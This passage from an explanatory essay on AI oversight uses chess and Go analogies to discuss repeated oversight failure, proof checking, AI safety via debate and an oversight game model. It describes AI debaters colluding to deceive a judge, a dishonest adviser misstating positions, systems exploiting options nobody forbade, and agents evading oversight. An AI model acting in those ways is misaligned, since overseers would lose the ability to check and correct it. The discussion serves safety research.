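Engels and colleagues also consider what happens when oversight has to succeed repeatedly. A chess player who loses to Leela can start a new game, but if any oversight failure is permanent and each round fails with probability p, the chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops below half after seven rounds if p is 10%, and after 69 rounds if p is 1%.

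### When checking is easier than finding

The size of the gap matters less when the stronger side can prove that its plan works. Suppose an engine playing White announces a forced checkmate in five, a sequence of five White moves and four Black ones. With 30 legal moves a turn, a complete search for the mate would cover about 20 trillion lines. If the engine supplies White's move for every situation, someone checking the claim needs to examine only Black's replies, which make 30⁴, or 810,000, lines. If every White move is a check and Black never has more than three legal replies, at most 81 lines remain. A patient club player could check them all, even if they couldn't have found the mate themselves.

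A claim that White is slightly better and should win eventually can't be checked this way, because the line ends in another position that someone must evaluate, not in checkmate. The dishonest adviser in Willis's debate exploited this by describing a series of captures accurately and lying about who stood better afterwards. Players can test such a claim by playing the position out many times, but one side may win only because the other defended badly.

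AI systems produced mathematical proofs in 2026 that a much weaker checker can verify. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, describes how an AI system proved a long-open conjecture in quantum computing and the proof checker Lean verified the proof. Lean tests each step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, so the result doesn't depend on how the proof was found or how clever the system that wrote it was. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

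Most plans in a game can't be proved to work, unless they end in checkmate or in a position that a tablebase covers. *Analysing KataGo* (2025) asks whether engines like KataGo can find exact solutions at all, which would matter in uses such as self-driving cars, where a tiny error can be serious. A company's plan is even harder to prove than a chess plan, because nobody can write down the behaviour of customers, competitors and prices as logical rules. An overseer could still ask a system to use steps that can be checked, and choose a slightly worse plan with a proof over a better one without.

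### Could a debate between strong players help a weak judge?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to check claims that are too large for a person to verify alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges who won. Each system only has to find a weak point in the other's case, rather than prove everything, and the judge then looks at that point.

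In the checkmate example, one debater says that White has a forced mate in five and the other denies it. The judge could ask the doubter for Black's best reply, then ask the first debater for White's answer, and continue until the line ends. The judge would see at most nine moves instead of examining 810,000 lines, and would only have to recognise whether the last move is checkmate. An honest debater can answer every reply if the mate is real, and an honest doubter can find a reply that refutes it if it isn't.

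Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe the benefit of debate. A judge with limited time can directly check answers to problems in NP, a class where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to verify. With debate, the same judge could in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes deciding who wins many board games under perfect play.

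This argument assumes that both debaters play optimally. The judge follows only one line, so a single missed refutation can make the wrong side win. A judge who watched AlphaGo's replies to Lee Sedol's wedge in game 4 would have concluded that the wedge worked, even if Redmond was right that AlphaGo could have refuted it. Two engines with the same blind spot about rings of stones could both overlook the point that should decide a debate.

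Real debates also usually end long before the question is settled, so the judge has to assess an unresolved argument. Engels and colleagues add that capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some answers may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. In their experiments, models with greater general ability were better judges but about equally persuasive debaters. On one of the four question sets, however, they were hardly better judges either.

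### How deployed AI differs from a game opponent

A board game is probably too optimistic a guide to oversight because its rules are fixed. Leela can't put its queen back on the board or change the clock, whereas an AI system at work may find an option that nobody thought to forbid. Unlike chess players, overseers can also change the rules partway through, by adding a restriction or calling in another system, though a new restriction helps only against a danger that somebody has noticed.

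In chess and Go, both players also see the whole position. An overseer may see only part of what a system has done, or a summary the system wrote, so the games probably make oversight look easier than it is. In poker, where opponents hide their cards, it takes far more rounds to tell who is stronger. But an overseer can sometimes read a system's logs or written reasoning, while Lee Sedol could not see AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning.

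Board games are too pessimistic a guide to overseeing systems that share some of their overseer's aims, because the players' aims are strictly opposed. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and a human who chooses whether to trust it or check. If their interests are suitably linked and asking lowers the agent's payoff, the agent can't gain by acting more independently in ways that harm the human. In one simulation, the overseer didn't know the agent's goal and could only pick random moves that avoided immediate danger. After training, this was still enough to prevent every safety violation, because the agent had learned to ask when it approached danger. But the human in this model can't override an agent that doesn't ask, so the result doesn't carry over to an agent that tries to avoid oversight. Board games may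 be too optimistic about such an agent, because a player at least knows that the opponent is trying to win.

Finally, games are too optimistic a guide to oversight, because players see the result of every game and can learn from their losses. An overseer may approve a harmful plan and never discover the harm, or discover it only when it can't be undone.
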